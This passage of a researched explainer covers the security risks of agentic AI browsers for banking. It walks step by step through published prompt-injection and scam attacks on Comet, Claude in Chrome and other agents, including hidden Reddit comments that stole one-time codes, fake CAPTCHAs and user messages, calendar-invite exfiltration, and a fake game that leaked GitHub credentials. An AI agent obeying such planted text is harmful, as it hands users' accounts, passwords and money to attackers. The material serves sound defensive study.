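# Agentic AI browsers and the risks of trusting them with banking

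## What an agentic browser is and how it differs from a chat assistant

An agentic browser is a web browser or browser extension in which an AI model can act on web pages for the user as well as read them. The model can click buttons, switch between tabs, and fill in and submit forms, often on sites where the user is already logged in. Several such products appeared in 2025, and by late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the AI search company Perplexity all offered one in some form. The developers present them as tools for bookings, price comparisons, email and paperwork. Banking is another obvious use, but a mistake or deception there can immediately cost the user money.

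A chat assistant answers in text and takes no action in the user's accounts. An agentic browser can use the same AI model, so the two products differ mostly in the software around the model. The word "agent" refers to the model together with the software that carries out the actions the model chooses.

### One request, two systems

If a user types "pay my electricity bill", a chat assistant replies with directions to log in to the supplier's site, open the billing page, check the amount, choose a card and confirm. It may search the web for the supplier's payment page first, but the user logs in, sees the amount and presses the button. If the directions mention a menu that no longer exists, the user loses a few minutes.

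An agentic browser responds to the same sentence by opening the supplier's site. The user logged in last week and the browser is still signed in, so no password is needed. The agent finds a bill for, say, $84, clicks "Pay" and selects the saved card. It then either submits the payment or pauses for a confirmation, in which the user must approve an action before the agent takes it.

Underneath, the agent runs a loop:

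1. The software captures the current page, as text, as a screenshot or as both, and sends it to the model with the user's request and a record of the steps so far.
2. The model picks an action and writes it out in a form the software can execute: click this button, type this text into that field, open this address.
3. The browser performs the action.
4. The software captures the page that results and sends it back to the model, and the cycle starts again. It ends when the model produces a final answer or a question for the user.

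Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes the same cycle in developers' terms. The model makes a "tool call" to read a page or open an email, and receives the content as a "tool result".

Paying one bill might take a dozen turns of this loop, and no programmer wrote the sequence in advance. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat this as one of the main differences from older software, whose developers largely fix the order of operations. They compare AI systems along seven design dimensions: how far the system can trust its inputs, how sensitive the data it can reach is, who decides the workflow, what actions it can take, what it remembers, which tools it has and what interface it presents. A simple chatbot is at the least flexible end of all seven. It uses no outside data or tools and can only reply. Web-browsing agents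 are at the opposite end for data sensitivity and actions, because they can reach arbitrary private information and change things in the world. Kim and colleagues argue that this flexibility generally makes systems less secure. In the electricity example, the agent's action at turn five depends partly on what it saw at turn four, on a page the user did not write.

### Sessions, cookies and origins

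The supplier's site didn't ask for a password because the browser sent it a cookie. Web servers handle each request separately, so when a user logs in, the site starts a logged-in session by giving the browser a cookie, a small piece of text that usually contains a long random string. The browser sends the cookie back with every later request to that site, which looks up the string and treats the request as the user's. The cookie doesn't show whether the user or the agent clicked, and both clicks produce much the same request. However, some sites look for other signs of automation, and US banks have begun to block agents.

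While a session lasts, its cookie is nearly as good as a password. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* advised people leaving the company's discontinued browser to handle cookie and session files as sensitive data. Banks commonly end a session after some minutes of inactivity, but a webmail session can run for weeks. Access to the mailbox matters because password-reset links arrive there, as do many one-time passwords (short codes, sent by email, text message or app, that prove identity for one login). An agent that can read the mail may therefore be able to get into accounts where the user is not logged in.

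Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops scripts from one origin reading data that belongs to another. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port. For `https://bank.example`, the scheme is "https", the host is "bank.example" and the port is 443, the default for that scheme. Two addresses that differ in any of the three have different origins. If a user has a bank open in one tab and a recipe blog in another, a hostile script on the blog may be able to make the browser send certain requests to the bank, but it cannot read the balance.

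The same-origin policy does not restrict an agent in the same way it restricts a script on a page. The user has let the agent read both the bank's tab and the blog's tab, so the same model reads the text of both. The agent can carry information from one tab to the other, as a person does when they read a number on one site and type it into the next, while every script on both pages still obeys the policy. A person would presumably ignore a blog comment asking for their bank balance, but whether an agent ignores it depends on how the model responds to that text and on any other checks the developer has put around the model.

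### Why page text can act as a command

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, or fragments of words. The sequence contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the page. As Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens". Markers indicate which part came from where, and developers train their models to give the parts different weight. But the markers are also part of the input, and the model relies on its training to interpret them.

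Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, coined the term "prompt injection" for the problem. He named it after SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Database programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's text through separate channels, but language models have no equivalent separation. An agent also can't ignore everything on a page that reads like an instruction, because it needs to follow some instructions, such as "enter your account number without spaces", to pay a bill.

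Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an agent reads, which the agent then follows as if the user had given them. In Kim and colleagues' classification, the indirect attacker has no direct contact with the agent, but prepares a web page or document and waits for the agent to retrieve it. They call this threat model the most constrained of those they consider, yet highly realistic. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker controls part of the user's input. Willison uses "jailbreaking" for a different attack, in which a person tricks a model into producing output that embarrasses its developer. He complains that developers who confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection dismiss prompt injection as somebody else's problem.

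The planted text may sit in a comment, an email or a form field, and the user may never see it. In a demonstration, researchers used hidden page text to take over a user's account through Comet, Perplexity's browser.

Kim and colleagues also list a related attack, malicious data injection, that involves no instructions. The attacker supplies a false value, such as a payment detail, and the agent uses it during a legitimate task. An electricity bill printed with the wrong account number would be an example. A filter that looks for commands hidden in a page would not detect this attack.

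In June 2025 Willison wrote that nobody knew how to prevent prompt injection with complete reliability. Developers have put a lot of work into the problem since. Anthropic now trains its models against a growing library of attacks, scans tool results for suspicious text before the model acts on them, and has a second model check each proposed action against the user's request. This work has clearly helped, but Anthropic says in the November 2026 version of *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* that its safeguards reduce the risk but cannot remove it.

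### Three conditions for data theft

Willison argues that an attacker can use prompt injection to steal a user's data when a system combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

A chat assistant can meet all three conditions in a small way. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a July 2026 case involving the ordinary Claude chat product, which had memories of past conversations and a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic had set a fixed rule that the tool could open only addresses the user had typed or a search had returned, to stop attackers from getting the model to put private details into a web address and visit it. A researcher, Ayush Paul, found that the tool could also follow links on pages it had already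 fetched. He built a site with one link for each letter of the alphabet and text that led the model to spell out facts about the user by following one link after another. From the links the model followed, Paul could read the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links.

So a few remembered facts and a restricted page-fetcher were enough to leak a name and an employer. An agentic browser is designed to have access to far more private data and untrusted content, and to have far more ways to send information out. The private data includes whatever the user's logged-in sessions display, which may include their inbox and bank statement. The untrusted content is the web itself, plus any email a stranger sends. The agent can send information out by opening a web address, filling in a form, posting a comment or writing a message, which are the tasks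 people install it to do.

Willison thinks the third condition is usually the easiest to remove. He welcomed Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that OpenAI began rolling out in June 2026, because it limits outgoing network requests by fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. This approach is awkward to apply to a browser, which needs outgoing requests to open pages and submit forms. A browser can still restrict which sites the agent may contact, or which of them it may visit during a single task.

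The test also covers only part of the danger to a bank account. Willison designed it for data theft, where the attacker has to get information out. If an agent can make payments, the attacker only has to show it a false instruction or a false account number. The money leaves through the payment itself, so no information has to leave by any other route.

### Four arrangements and what each can reach

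The damage an attack or a mistake can do depends heavily on where the agent runs and whose sessions it uses. The products use four different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Example | Logins available to the agent | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent built into the user's own browser | Comet on Windows and macOS; Gemini in Chrome | The user's existing ones | Potentially any site where the user is logged in |
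| Extension added to the user's browser | Claude in Chrome; ChatGPT's Chrome extension | The user's existing ones | The same sites, subject to the extension's permissions |
| Remote browser run by the provider | ChatGPT's cloud browser | Only those the user sets up there | Public pages, and accounts the user has signed in to remotely |
| Data connection without a browser | An email account connected to ChatGPT | An authorisation for that one service | The data and operations that the service offers |

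Although an extension is packaged differently from a built-in agent, it exposes an individual with a bank tab open to much the same risk. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, the Chrome option lets ChatGPT work in the user's regular browser, including on sites where the user is already signed in. Anthropic describes Claude in Chrome in almost the same terms. The extension is easier to remove than a built-in agent, and a company's administrator can confine Claude in Chrome to approved domains.

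The remote browser starts with less access to the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a separate computer with its own cookies and no access to the tabs, saved passwords or existing logins on the user's device. One of its suggested tasks is signing in to a utility account to compare plans, which is close to the electricity bill example. The user types the password into a secure form that sends it straight to the remote browser, and the model never sees it. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* adds that the service then keeps the cookies instead of the password. This protects the password well but the account less, because the session stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it, and the agent can keep working after the user has closed the computer. However, OpenAI has the agent ask for confirmation before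 it makes a payment.

Some products combine features of these designs. The desktop apps for both ChatGPT and Claude contain a browser that runs on the user's own machine but keeps separate cookies. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends it for public pages and for work that the user wants to keep inside the app. When Anthropic's version first opens, it offers to import cookies from the user's normal browser. According to Anthropic, every site in the import list starts out selected, with banking, email and sign-in providers labelled and placed at the top. The labels help users who read the list, but anyone who clicks straight through gives the browser their sessions for every listed site, including banks, even though Anthropic strongly advises against using the product for financial accounts. Punto Informatico's *Perplexity Comet* reported in March 2026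 that Comet on the iPhone acts through a remote browser, but that Perplexity sends that browser the user's cookies, with the user's permission. A remote browser may therefore also have access to the user's accounts, depending on which cookies it holds.

A data connection works differently because the agent doesn't operate a web page. It sends requests to an interface that the other company has built for software, and that company decides what the interface can do. If a bank grants read-only access, the agent can see balances and transactions but can't move money through the connection, whatever text it reads on a page. This is an enforced limit because ordinary software applies it regardless of the model's output. It also means the agent can't pay the electricity bill through that connection. OpenAI advises users to prefer a connected app over the cloud browser where one supports the task.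 However, a connection doesn't make the content that comes through it safe. Willison gives a connected mailbox as an example of a perfect source of untrusted content, since an attacker can send it an email.

### Products in December 2026

Comet is the oldest of the main products still on sale. Perplexity released it for Windows and macOS in July 2025, made it free that October, and later brought it to Android and the iPhone. The agent now costs extra. *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* (Cubbins, 2026) reported in September that Perplexity had put browser control behind "Computer credits", which annoyed people who already paid for a subscription. *Perplexity updates Comet browser with optimization for iPhone Duo* (Cubbins, 2026) covered a new iPhone version on 20 October. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026)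 reported on 30 November a class action over whether the setting that controls Comet's access to browsing history works.

Claude in Chrome began as a pilot in 2025, and by late August 2026 Anthropic had opened it to every paid Claude plan. Since the general release, Claude by default no longer needs the user's approval for every action, because a classifier (a smaller model trained to sort safe actions from unsafe ones) checks each one first. Users can switch this off and approve actions themselves. The extension runs in Chrome on a computer, and at its general release it did not support phones or other browsers built on the same code.

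Google has added its agent to Chrome, a browser that people already use. Gemini in Chrome mainly summarises pages and answers questions about them, while a feature called auto browse acts on them. Google was still testing auto browse with US subscribers to its AI Pro and Ultra plans in April 2026, according to Thurrott's *Gemini in Chrome Expands to Users in Asia-Pacific Markets*. On 18 August, Dsilva's (2026) *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* announced the assistant for all Android users in the United States and auto browse for those who subscribe to Pro or Ultra. Her example of a suitable task is booking parking for an event.

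OpenAI launched its separate browser, ChatGPT Atlas, for macOS in October 2025 and shut it down on 9 August 2026, moving the agent's functions into the ChatGPT desktop app, the Chrome extension and the cloud browser. The cloud browser shows how quickly facts in this field go out of date. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it could not sign in to websites or complete payments, and a task that needed either one stopped. MacStories described sign-ins in August. By November, the same help page described sessions that persist between tasks and payments that go ahead once the user confirms them. A safety judgement made in July would therefore not have covered use of the product while logged in to a website.

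## Comet: hidden page text that took over an account

Brave, which makes a competing browser, published an attack on Perplexity's Comet on 20 August 2025. Its staff were building an agent of their own, called Leo, and had been examining other products for comparison. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, trace the flaw to the way Comet handled a request to summarise a page. It passed part of the page to the model without separating the page's text from the user's request. To show what an attacker could do with this, they built a demonstration around a single comment on Reddit, the discussion site:

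1. The attacker posts a comment containing instructions for the agent. A spoiler tag hides the text from human readers unless they click on it.
2. A user opens the page in Comet and clicks the button that asks for a summary.
3. Comet sends the page to the model, including the hidden comment, and the model follows the instructions.
4. The agent opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address there.
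5. It goes to a Perplexity login page and enters that address, and Perplexity emails the user a one-time password.
6. It opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the code.
7. It returns to Reddit and posts the email address and the code as a reply to the attacker's comment.

The attacker could then log in to Perplexity as the user. After clicking the summary button, the user did nothing further.

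### What each step needed

The attacker needed only a Reddit account to plant the instructions. The attack then depended on the user asking for a summary, a routine request for an AI browser. Comet's agent could open other sites while summarising the Reddit page. Chaikin and Sahib ask why a browser should need to open someone's email to summarise a Reddit discussion.

Reading the email address required a logged-in session at Perplexity. That session alone would not have given the attacker the account, because the cookie that keeps a session open doesn't normally appear in page text, where the agent could copy it. A one-time password is much easier to steal because it is a few characters long, it arrives as readable text, and in this case the attacker could use it from another computer.

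The agent could only trigger a code by logging in, and the browser was already logged in, so the instructions sent the agent to Perplexity's address with an extra full stop at the end. The internet's naming system treats `bank.example` and `bank.example.` as the same name, so a request to either normally reaches the same servers. But a browser treats them as different hosts and doesn't send one host's cookie to the other. Without the login cookie, Perplexity's site treated the agent as a new visitor and offered to email a code.

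The last two steps required the user to be logged in to Gmail and presumably to Reddit, which doesn't accept replies from people without an account. The attacker also had to use the code before it expired. Logging out of either site would have stopped this version of the attack, but an attacker can also send data out by having the agent visit a web address that contains it.

The same-origin policy didn't apply because the attack used no script. The browser opened each site normally, with that site's own cookies, and the model's input carried the email address and the code between sites. United Nations University's *Perplexity Comet an enterprise security perspective on the latest AI browser* points out that systems treat such actions as legitimate activity by the user, so there was no obvious reason for the websites to block them.

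Some later sources overstate what Brave did. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes the demonstration as including access to banking portals. Chaikin and Sahib name banks among the possible targets, but their demonstration went no further than the Perplexity account, and they report no real victims.

### The incomplete fixes

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and made an initial fix, which Brave found incomplete when it retested on 28 July. On 11 August Brave gave Perplexity a week's notice that it would publish. A test on 13 August suggested that the attack no longer worked, so Brave's 20 August post described the flaw as patched. Brave then tested again, found that Perplexity still hadn't fully fixed this kind of attack, and reported it a second time.

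PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying, "This vulnerability is fixed." The executive added that the company had a robust bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and had worked directly with Brave on the repair. Both companies could be right if Perplexity had blocked the demonstrated attack but Brave was still getting through with variants of it.

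Brave recommended that browsers clearly separate the user's instructions from page content when sending both to the model. Willison (2025) doubted that this would work, since both still reach the model as one sequence of tokens. He expected that an agentic browser extension could not be built safely at all, and noted that Brave was developing an agentic feature too.

Brave's other recommendations depend less on the model that reads the page. It wanted browsers to check each proposed action against the user's request, ask the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email, and keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing. A confirmation before the Reddit reply would have given the user a chance to stop the code from being sent, if they read what they were approving. Isolation between sites, which Google and several research groups have pursued, could have kept an agent working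 on Reddit out of Gmail.

Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025), published on 21 October, describes another way to attack Comet, which Brave had reported to Perplexity on 1 October. Users could give the assistant a screenshot of a page, and an attacker could put instructions in the image that were too faint for a person to notice. The post also describes an attack on another browser, Fellou, that used visible instructions. The user only had to ask the assistant to go to the attacker's page, not to summarize it. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib argues that these later findings showed an industry-wide problem rather than one company's bad security practice.

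### The audit before launch

Perplexity had reason to expect this kind of attack. It had hired Trail of Bits, a security firm, to test Comet before launch, and the firm ran its audit in April 2025. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026, describes four techniques for getting the agent to follow text on a page:

- *Summarization instructions* are directions that claim to explain how to summarise the page.
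- *Fake security mechanisms* imitate something like a CAPTCHA, the test that websites use to tell people from bots.
- *Fake system instructions* copy the look of the developer's own standing instructions.
- *Fake user requests* copy the look of a message from the user.

The testers combined these into five exploits. In each, the user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled, and the agent sent the contents of the user's Gmail to the attacker's server.

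For the CAPTCHA version, the testers built a page with a supposed abuse check. To pass it, the agent had to visit a second page and copy all its text. The second page redirected the browser to Gmail, so the agent copied the user's emails and submitted them as proof of good behaviour. The testers had added text promising that the site would discard the data at once and threatening a 24-hour lockout if the agent refused.

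Another exploit presented the article as three fragments that the agent had to fetch and join. The address of the first fragment also redirected to Gmail. The agent put the text of the emails in a web address on the attacker's site and opened it, which sent the text to the attacker. Neither exploit had to tell the agent to open Gmail, so a filter looking for that instruction would have found nothing. In a third exploit, the page required a security "validator" to approve its content, and the validator returned "SAFE" while collecting the emails.

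The user-impersonation exploit worked in two stages. The first page carried a fake message in which the user apologised for picking the wrong page, sent the agent to another one, and authorised it to share personal information with that site. The second page used this permission to ask for the emails.

The remaining exploit was a variant of the fragments attack. It opened with a false system warning that the agent was at risk of being shut down for poor performance. The testers had accidentally misspelt three words, and the agent obeyed this version. When they corrected the spelling, it identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it.

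Trail of Bits tested this exploit against one early version of Comet and doesn't say how often it ran each version of the exploit, so the result doesn't show that bad spelling helps attackers in general. But both versions contained the same request, and obeying either would have sent the user's emails to a stranger. An ordinary program that stopped Gmail text from being sent to unknown servers would have blocked both. The model's judgement depended on spelling, which had no bearing on the danger, so a developer who tested only the corrected version would have recorded a successful defence.

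Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit helped the company find and close these gaps before launch. Comet came out in July 2025, and within the month Brave had developed an attack on it. Like all five exploits, the attack began with a request for a summary.

### Recognising an attack and following it anyway

Models have improved a good deal since April 2025. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), researchers at Perplexity, Purdue University and Rutgers University, tested fifteen models in *BrowseSafe++*. Each model first classified pages as attacked or clean, then worked as an agent on a task that involved the same attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page as an attack in the classification test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, compared with about 2% for GPT-5.5.

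A developer might respond by putting a separate detector in front of the agent. GPT-6 Astra was the best general-purpose model for this, but it also flagged about 14% to 15% of clean pages, which would irritate users. A small detector that the researchers trained for the task did better, with false alarms on 1% to 7% of clean pages, depending on the page's format.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains by trying again. With injections used exactly as first written, the attack success rate (the share of test attacks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted) was between 0.5% and 4% for the seven agents they tested. They then ran an adaptive attacker, which changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds, with up to 64 attempts at each task. The rate rose to 31% for Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five. Attacks that had to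 change something in an application, which are closer to making a payment, succeeded less often against the two strongest agents, at 8% for Sonnet 5 and 29% for GPT-5.5.

These figures come from models in a sandbox and don't measure Comet with all its safeguards. The adaptive test also left out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, though both were available by then. Still, the researchers based 32,187 of their 38,675 attacked pages on injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. They added categories for fake verification requests and fake policy updates because they kept finding them, and both closely resemble the ones Trail of Bits had invented for its audit. Many of the injections tried to override the agent's preferences, so not every planted instruction is an attempt at theft.

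### PleaseFix: attacks by calendar invitation

On 3 March 2026 Zenity (2026), a company that sells security software for AI agents, announced a family of attacks it calls PleaseFix. The name adapts ClickFix, a scam in which an attacker uses a fake error message to trick someone into pasting a harmful command into their own computer. In PleaseFix, the attacker tricks the AI agent instead of the person.

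Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* shows how one meeting invitation led to the theft of files from the user's computer. In these attacks, which Zenity calls "zero-click", the user doesn't click on anything malicious but does have to ask Comet to deal with the invitation. The invitation began with believable details of a job interview. Below a long run of blank lines, the researchers placed text that looked to the agent like a clickable button, along with a note claiming that the normal "Yes" button was broken. They had already extracted Comet's internal instructions, and they wrote the note in the format Comet uses for reminders to itself.

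The fake button led to the attacker's website, where instructions in Hebrew presented the next steps as a treasure hunt. The researchers had found that switching languages helped them get past Comet's safeguards. The agent searched the computer's folders, opened a file of credentials, and sent the contents to the attacker's site as part of a web address. In one run Comet displayed a warning after sending the data, and in another it displayed none.

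Zenity Labs had refined the invitation using two of its own Google accounts, one as attacker and one as victim. A criminal could test invitations the same way, then send the real victim only the one that worked. The low success rates of fixed, untested injections therefore offer little reassurance.

A second Zenity Labs post, also titled *PerplexedBrowser*, describes using a calendar invitation to attack 1Password, a password manager that had a partnership with Perplexity. The 1Password browser extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and signed the user in to the 1Password website automatically. Comet opened the vault there, revealed a stored password and sent it to the attacker. In a longer version, it changed the 1Password account's own password to one the attacker had chosen, then sent out the account's email address and Secret Key, a long code needed to sign in on a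 new device. Comet then told the user it had finished the task.

Perplexity treated the file theft as critical, although the repair took nearly four months from the first report:

- **22 October 2025:** Zenity Labs reports the attack.
- **23 January 2026:** Perplexity issues a fix that blocks the agent from opening addresses on the local disk, whatever the model decides.
- **27 January:** Zenity Labs gets past the block by writing the address in a different form.
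- **11 February:** Perplexity issues a second patch, which Zenity Labs confirms two days later.

Zenity's overview *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, online in November 2026, describes another bypass that used a different ending on the address. Zenity says it reported the bypasses to Perplexity but doesn't say whether the company has closed the latest one. Blocking the address in ordinary code is a much better defence than asking the model to be careful, but programmers still have to anticipate every way of writing it.

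The response to the 1Password attack left more for users to do. 1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability, then added settings that turn off automatic sign-in and make the extension ask before it fills in a password. Perplexity improved its detection of injections, made the agent ask for confirmation more often, and let users list sites where the agent may not operate. Zenity Labs considers that list the strongest of Perplexity's three measures and says it would have prevented the whole attack. But users had to turn these settings on themselves, and in March 2026 The Decoder reported that the default configuration remained exposed.

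### Why access to email can mean access to other accounts

Brave's attack and all five Trail of Bits exploits relied on access to Gmail. A site that emails a reset link or a login code, as Perplexity did, treats anyone who can read the mailbox as the account's owner.

An attacker who controls an agent with access to the user's mailbox can use it to reset the user's passwords on other sites. The agent, or the attacker on another computer, enters the user's email address on a site's "forgotten password" page. The agent opens the reset email and either follows the link or passes it on, and the attacker chooses a new password. This works however strong the old password was. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance where the user has accounts, because receipts and statements in the same mailbox will show that.

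Zenity has demonstrated this against Claude in Chrome, starting with one malicious email and a user who asked for a summary of the inbox. According to Zenity, the attacker gained control of the victim's Slack, X and Claude accounts after a second copy of Claude carried out the password resets. Zenity says it disclosed the findings to Anthropic, and that the attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. So keeping an agent away from the bank's website protects less than it seems to if the agent can still read the bank's emails.

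### What would carry over to a bank account

None of these researchers attacked a bank. Security also varies between banks, so the table applies the Reddit attack to common controls, which a particular bank may not use.

| Step in the Reddit attack | Against a bank | Control that could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text reaches the model | Works unchanged | None at the bank |
| Agent reads details on an account page | Works while the user is logged in | Automatic logout after a few minutes |
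| Agent triggers a one-time password | An email address alone is often not enough | A password or passkey before the bank sends a code |
| Agent reads the code in Gmail | Works if the bank sends codes by email | A code by text message, or approval in a phone app |
| Attacker logs in from another computer | Works if the bank accepts the code there | Extra checks on new devices, or a code tied to the browser that requested it |

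Some of these controls are weaker with an agent in the browser. A password manager that automatically fills in the bank password removes the obstacle in the third row, much as 1Password's automatic sign-in did for Zenity Labs. The agent can also reach text messages if the user reads them in a browser tab, as some messaging services allow.

An attacker may also not need to log in. If the user has the bank's site open, the attacker could use injected text to instruct the agent to transfer money. A check on new devices wouldn't help, because the request comes from the user's usual computer with a valid cookie. The nearest parallel is the 1Password attack, where Zenity Labs found that a second login factor would have kept an outsider from signing in with the stolen details, but wouldn't have stopped the agent from reading passwords in a vault that was already open.

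In an open session, the controls that matter are those the bank applies to the payment itself. Many banks ask for fresh proof of identity before the first payment to a new recipient, and some limit or delay that payment. An approval request on the customer's phone, showing the recipient and the amount, is probably the hardest control for the agent to get round, because a browser agent normally can't read or press anything on the phone. The customer still has to notice a wrong recipient. Some scams need no hidden instructions, because the false payment details look right to both the agent and the customer.

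## Fake shops and fake bank emails: agents deceived as people are

In August 2025 the security company Guardio published three tests of Perplexity's Comet. Two used scams that criminals have long used on people, and the third used hidden instructions. In the first test, described in *Scamlexity*, the researchers used Lovable, an AI website builder, to make a fake Walmart shop. They opened it in Comet, as a shopper might after clicking a misleading advertisement, and typed "Buy me an Apple Watch". The agent added a watch to the cart, filled in the address and card details saved in the browser, and placed the order without asking for confirmation. Google Safe Browsing, which warns browsers about dangerous sites, was active but did not block the page.

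For the second test, the researchers posed as a Wells Fargo investment manager in an email sent from a new Proton Mail address. The email linked to a real phishing page that had been online for several days. Comet marked the email as a to-do item from the bank, opened the link without checking the address, asked the user to enter their login details and helped fill in the form. Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* reports that Comet entered the username and password by itself, but in Guardio's account the user took part. Guardio worries that the user never sees the sender's address and reaches the page through an assistant they trust.

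The third test began with a message, supposedly from a doctor's office, that linked to blood test results. The linked page showed a CAPTCHA, which Comet would normally leave to the user. Invisible text described it as a special version that an AI could solve by clicking a button. The agent clicked, and the browser downloaded a file. Guardio's file was harmless, but a criminal could have supplied malware.

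Guardio's tests show that the shop, email and CAPTCHA scams could work on Comet, but not how often. Guardio says it ran the shop test "multiple times" without giving a count, and it gives no number of runs for the email or the CAPTCHA. In some runs of the shop test Comet refused, in some it asked the user to complete the checkout, and in some it paid. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Comet stopped only occasionally, a stronger claim than Guardio's own. iTnews also tried shopping with Comet, and reported in *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* that the agent filled a cart but would not enter personal or payment details. Guardio's tests had no human participants for comparison. They also don't measure how often an agent would meet a scam in ordinary use, because they started with the user already on the fake site or the scam message already in the inbox.

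### Why a filter can miss a fake shop

The CAPTCHA test was an indirect prompt injection, but the fake shop gave the agent no new instructions. The user had already told the agent to buy a watch, and the site falsely indicated that the seller was Walmart and that a watch would arrive. An agent that falls for this deception is still trying to do what the user asked.

A filter for hidden instructions may find nothing on a fake shop, as with the electricity bill that carries a wrong account number. Everything on the site can be visible and ordinary, including the price, the "Add to cart" button and the box for the card number, and a filter that blocked such text would block real shops too. Checking each action against the user's request, as Brave recommended and Anthropic now does, may not help either, because the user did ask to buy a watch. The agent needs evidence from outside the site about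 who runs it, such as a reliable record of Walmart's real domain, because the scammer wrote everything on the page.

### Harmful requests that fit the task

In *When Bots Take the Bait* (January 2026), Wu, Hong and colleagues measured how well this kind of persuasion works. They call the attack AgentBait. Their 500 tasks covered shopping, job applications, travel, surveys and email. Each page combined a form of persuasion, such as urgency or a trusted name, with a harmful request, such as a download or a demand for a card number. They tested five open-source agent frameworks, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average, and no framework's average was below 62.6%.

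The researchers also varied how well the harmful request fitted the user's goal. About 54% of attacks succeeded when the two conflicted, for example when the user had asked the agent only to read reviews and the page offered a download. About 74% succeeded when the request seemed to fit but asked for too much, such as a bank card number to register for a website. The highest rate, 81.0%, came when the request fitted the goal completely and the page contradicted facts in the agent's instructions. In one example, the instructions give Bank of America's real domain and the message comes from "bankofanerica.com".

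A smaller experiment suggests why. The agent had to register for a course, and the form ended with an extra, harmful request. That request succeeded 55.0% of the time by itself, 78.4% when the page said the step was needed to complete registration for that course, and 48.4% when the page named a different course.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the study included no commercial browsers. The frameworks' developers acknowledged the researchers' report, but the paper describes no fix. It proposes a defence called Supervisor, which checks before each action whether the page matches the facts in the agent's instructions and whether the user's request authorises the action. Supervisor reduced successful attacks by 78.1% on average, while completion of harmless tasks fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. But the first check works only if the instructions contain a true fact to compare with the page, and someone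 who asks for an Apple Watch is unlikely to mention Walmart's domain.

An attacker can also succeed without knowing what the user asked for. In *LoginTrap* (August 2026), Guo, Zhang and colleagues cloned real web pages and added a pop-up that made logging in look necessary. Its button led to a login form that the attacker controlled. The researchers had GPT-4o write text to suit each page, then tested it on two models standing in for the agent, one of them with a reminder to avoid suspicious instructions. If either model ignored the login button, their program revised the text and tried again.

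Guo and colleagues used 80 cloned pages and 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding or comparing information. Agents using the Browser Use framework with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek-V3.2 clicked the false login button in 93% of tasks and entered sensitive information in 86%. Every page succeeded at least once within nine attempts. Across three frameworks running GPT-4o, the attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average. The researchers tested no commercial browser and report no fix by a developer.

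LoginTrap falls between deception and injection. The paper calls it prompt injection because the pop-up exists to steer the agent. But real sites often ask visitors to log in before they continue, and the wording alone doesn't show whether the request is honest. The agents also had the user's details in their instructions. In an ordinary browser, a password manager may hold the password instead. It normally offers a password only on the domain where the user saved it, so it would leave the attacker's form blank.

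### A game with false rules

BioShocking, a demonstration that The Hacker News (2026) reported in June, combines a false story with an instruction to take data. LayerX, a browser-security company, named it after the video game *BioShock*, in which a brainwashed character obeys a trigger phrase. The user opens a page containing a puzzle and asks the agent to play:

1. The page asks for the sum of 2 and 2, and rejects the answer 4.
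2. The agent tries 5, which the page accepts, and it concludes that wrong answers win.
3. The page tells the agent to open another address on the same site and copy the contents of a text box.
4. That address redirects to the user's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The agent copies login credentials from a file there.
5. The agent hands the credentials to the game and reports that it has won.

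The redirect resembles the one Trail of Bits used to reach Gmail through Comet. LayerX tested ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome and three smaller browsers, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. All six disclosed the credentials, which LayerX had planted for the test. LayerX published no success rates or model versions, so the result shows the attack was possible in each product but can't be used to rank them or predict how newer versions would do.

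LayerX reported the attack to Anthropic in January 2026, after reporting it to the other five companies in October 2025. OpenAI fixed it in Atlas, a browser it has since discontinued. Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and the makers of the three smaller browsers did not respond. LayerX lists Anthropic's patch as failed. LayerX recommends that an agent ask for confirmation before reading data from a site where the user is logged in, which would have interrupted the game at step 4.

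### More caution with passwords than with payments

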